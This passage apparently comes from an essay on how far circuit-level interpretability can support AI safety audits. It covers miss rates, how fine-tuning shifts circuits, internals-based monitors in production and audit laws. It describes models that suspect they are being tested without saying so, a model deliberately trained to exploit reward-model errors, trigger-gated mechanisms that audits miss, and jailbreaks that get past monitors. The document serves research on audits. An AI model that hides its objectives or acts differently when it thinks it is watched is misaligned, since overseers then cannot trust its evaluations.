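The number of places to look grows quickly with the number of heads a mechanism might involve. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which is far smaller than current models, form 10,296 pairs and about 481 million sets of five. These counts exclude its MLP blocks and any mechanism spread across parts of several heads.

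Better neuron labels would help a safety audit, but they wouldn't be enough. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) calls this an important update but disputes that it shows interpretability is close to solved. The model has more than 1.6 million MLP neurons, so the remaining 10% is a large number. A harmful mechanism could also consist entirely of neurons whose labels look harmless, much as no single head in the IOI circuit does the whole task.

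The search for a mechanism also depends on inputs. If a mechanism acts only when a certain phrase appears, ablations on prompts without that phrase will not reveal it. Researchers could examine the weights directly, but they would have to recognise the mechanism without seeing it work.

How much a clean search should reassure anyone depends on how often the search would have found a real problem. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that the mechanism exists, and the method never raises false alarms. After a search that finds nothing:

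probability it exists = 0.1 × miss rate / (0.1 × miss rate + 0.9)

The probability falls to about 1% if the method misses 10% of such mechanisms, but only to about 7% if it misses 70%. Researchers can estimate the miss rate by planting mechanisms in models and searching for them, but planted mechanisms may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

### After further training

A circuit claim applies to one set of weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights, and ordinary performance tests may not show that the mechanism has changed too. He and colleagues found that circuit size changed during training in ten small recurrent networks while accuracy stayed the same. Fine-tuning also shifted the circuits in Mistral-7B.

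The auditor can repeat the test directly on the new model with the same inputs, ablation and metric, after checking that those inputs still resemble deployment. This takes little compute for a claim about a known circuit, since certification can take only a few hundred trials. If the claim is that a mechanism is absent, the auditor has to repeat the whole search, because training may have created the mechanism somewhere new.

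To predict that a finding will survive future training, an auditor would need evidence from many similar training runs. Even then, the prediction would apply only to the kinds of training data and methods used in those runs.

### Model internals in current audits

Developers already use evidence from inside models, but little of it consists of circuit claims. In 2025, for example, developers could subtract the test-awareness direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without identifying the components that produced or used it.

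For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a method that translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate. The reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

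In the audit, the method helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Its descriptions of the model's internal state suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This gave the researchers a hypothesis they could check against the training data, and it led them to faulty examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

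The descriptions also indicated that the model sometimes suspected it was in a test without saying so. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the measured rate of such suspicion exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model rarely mentioned it in most of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compare this measure with what the model believed. They checked instead that the measure was higher on tests than on real traffic and fell when they made the test prompts more realistic.

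The descriptions can also be false. For instance, when a text is about a historical dynasty, they might name a king it never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over neighbouring tokens, and check conclusions with other methods, including attribution graphs. Circuits are thus used in the audit as corroboration.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the company doesn't believe that Claude Mythos Preview has dangerous coherent goals, which is close to a claim of absence. The main evidence comes from an alignment audit, internal use, monitoring of training data and experience with earlier models. Anthropic argues that the earlier models couldn't have hidden such goals reliably through so much use, so warning signs would have appeared. It gave the comparison with earlier models less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger step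 up in capability. It takes additional reassurance from a "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models.

Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic relies on interpretability alongside training monitoring, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

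OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a more behavioural approach with three methods: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that search for situations in which a model misbehaves. None of them requires a claim about a circuit. OpenAI warns that rare failures may take a long time to observe, and that evidence that was good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

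### Tests with a planted problem

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a problem deliberately trained into a language model. They trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three discovered it, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

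This is good evidence that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same problem to AI agents. Agents with text descriptions of the activations found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without the training data.

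Both exercises concern one planted objective in one model, so they can't provide a general miss rate for claims that something is absent. They also tested whether auditors could identify the objective, which is possible without knowing the circuit that carries it out.

### Monitors in production

Some tools based on model internals now run while people use the models. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes that need little compute check activations first and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's system screens for dangerous weapons requests and Google DeepMind's for cyberattacks. Both target misuse by people, not misaligned behaviour by the model. Known jailbreaks got past every method in the Google DeepMind work more than 1% of the time.

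Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises this kind of work over a complete account of how networks operate. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

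A monitor can be useful even if no circuit claim supports it. The developer can measure how many known cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. As with the sample of 3,000 prompts, those rates may change when the traffic or the model changes.

### What audit laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It doesn't specifically require evidence about circuits or other learned mechanisms. The European Commission can request access to a model through its API or other technical means, including source code, so regulators could in principle test its internals.

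The Illinois law SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check from records whether a company followed its own safety procedures, so an audit requirement doesn't by itself make evidence about mechanisms necessary. A finding about a circuit, by contrast, requires experiments on the model.

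Some older rules come closer to requiring reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that the law requires explanations for mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that work. But an explanation of one applicant's result is a claim about that applicant's inputs, and doesn't show that the model has no discriminatory mechanism.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has also proposed a law that would require independent testing and place evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Access matters because some claims about mechanisms cannot be settled from behaviour. He and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs but have different internal connections. Reading only the output at the usual delay cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run, but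 recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials.

### One check among several

Circuit evidence could be useful in an audit because it may reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. Amodei argues that better interpretability could help set bounds on the errors a model might make. Even a method that misses many problems can help if its failures are independent of those of other methods. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and examining the internals misses 50%. If the misses are independent, 5% of dangerous models pass both.

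Behavioural tests and interpretability often won't miss problems independently. If auditors study the internals using the same prompts as the behavioural tests, both will miss a mechanism that is never active on those prompts, and the combined miss rate could stay at 10%. Interpretability adds more when auditors use different inputs or when it leads them to new ones, as the text descriptions did when they pointed to faulty training data.

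Critics worry that circuit evidence gives false assurance. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that on the strongest available measures, including strict tests of whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient, every existing technique scores zero. Researchers reasonably use weaker measures to make progress, but someone reading an audit may not realise that a 90% score comes from one of them.

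False assurance is most harmful when it leads people to relax other checks. In the example above, suppose the developer cuts back its behavioural tests because the circuit looks convincing, and the reduced tests miss 30% of dangerous models. Even if the two checks miss models independently, 15% of dangerous models now pass both, compared with 10% when the developer used only the original behavioural tests. A confirmed harmful circuit can justify delaying a release, but failure to find one is a poor reason to do less behavioural testing.
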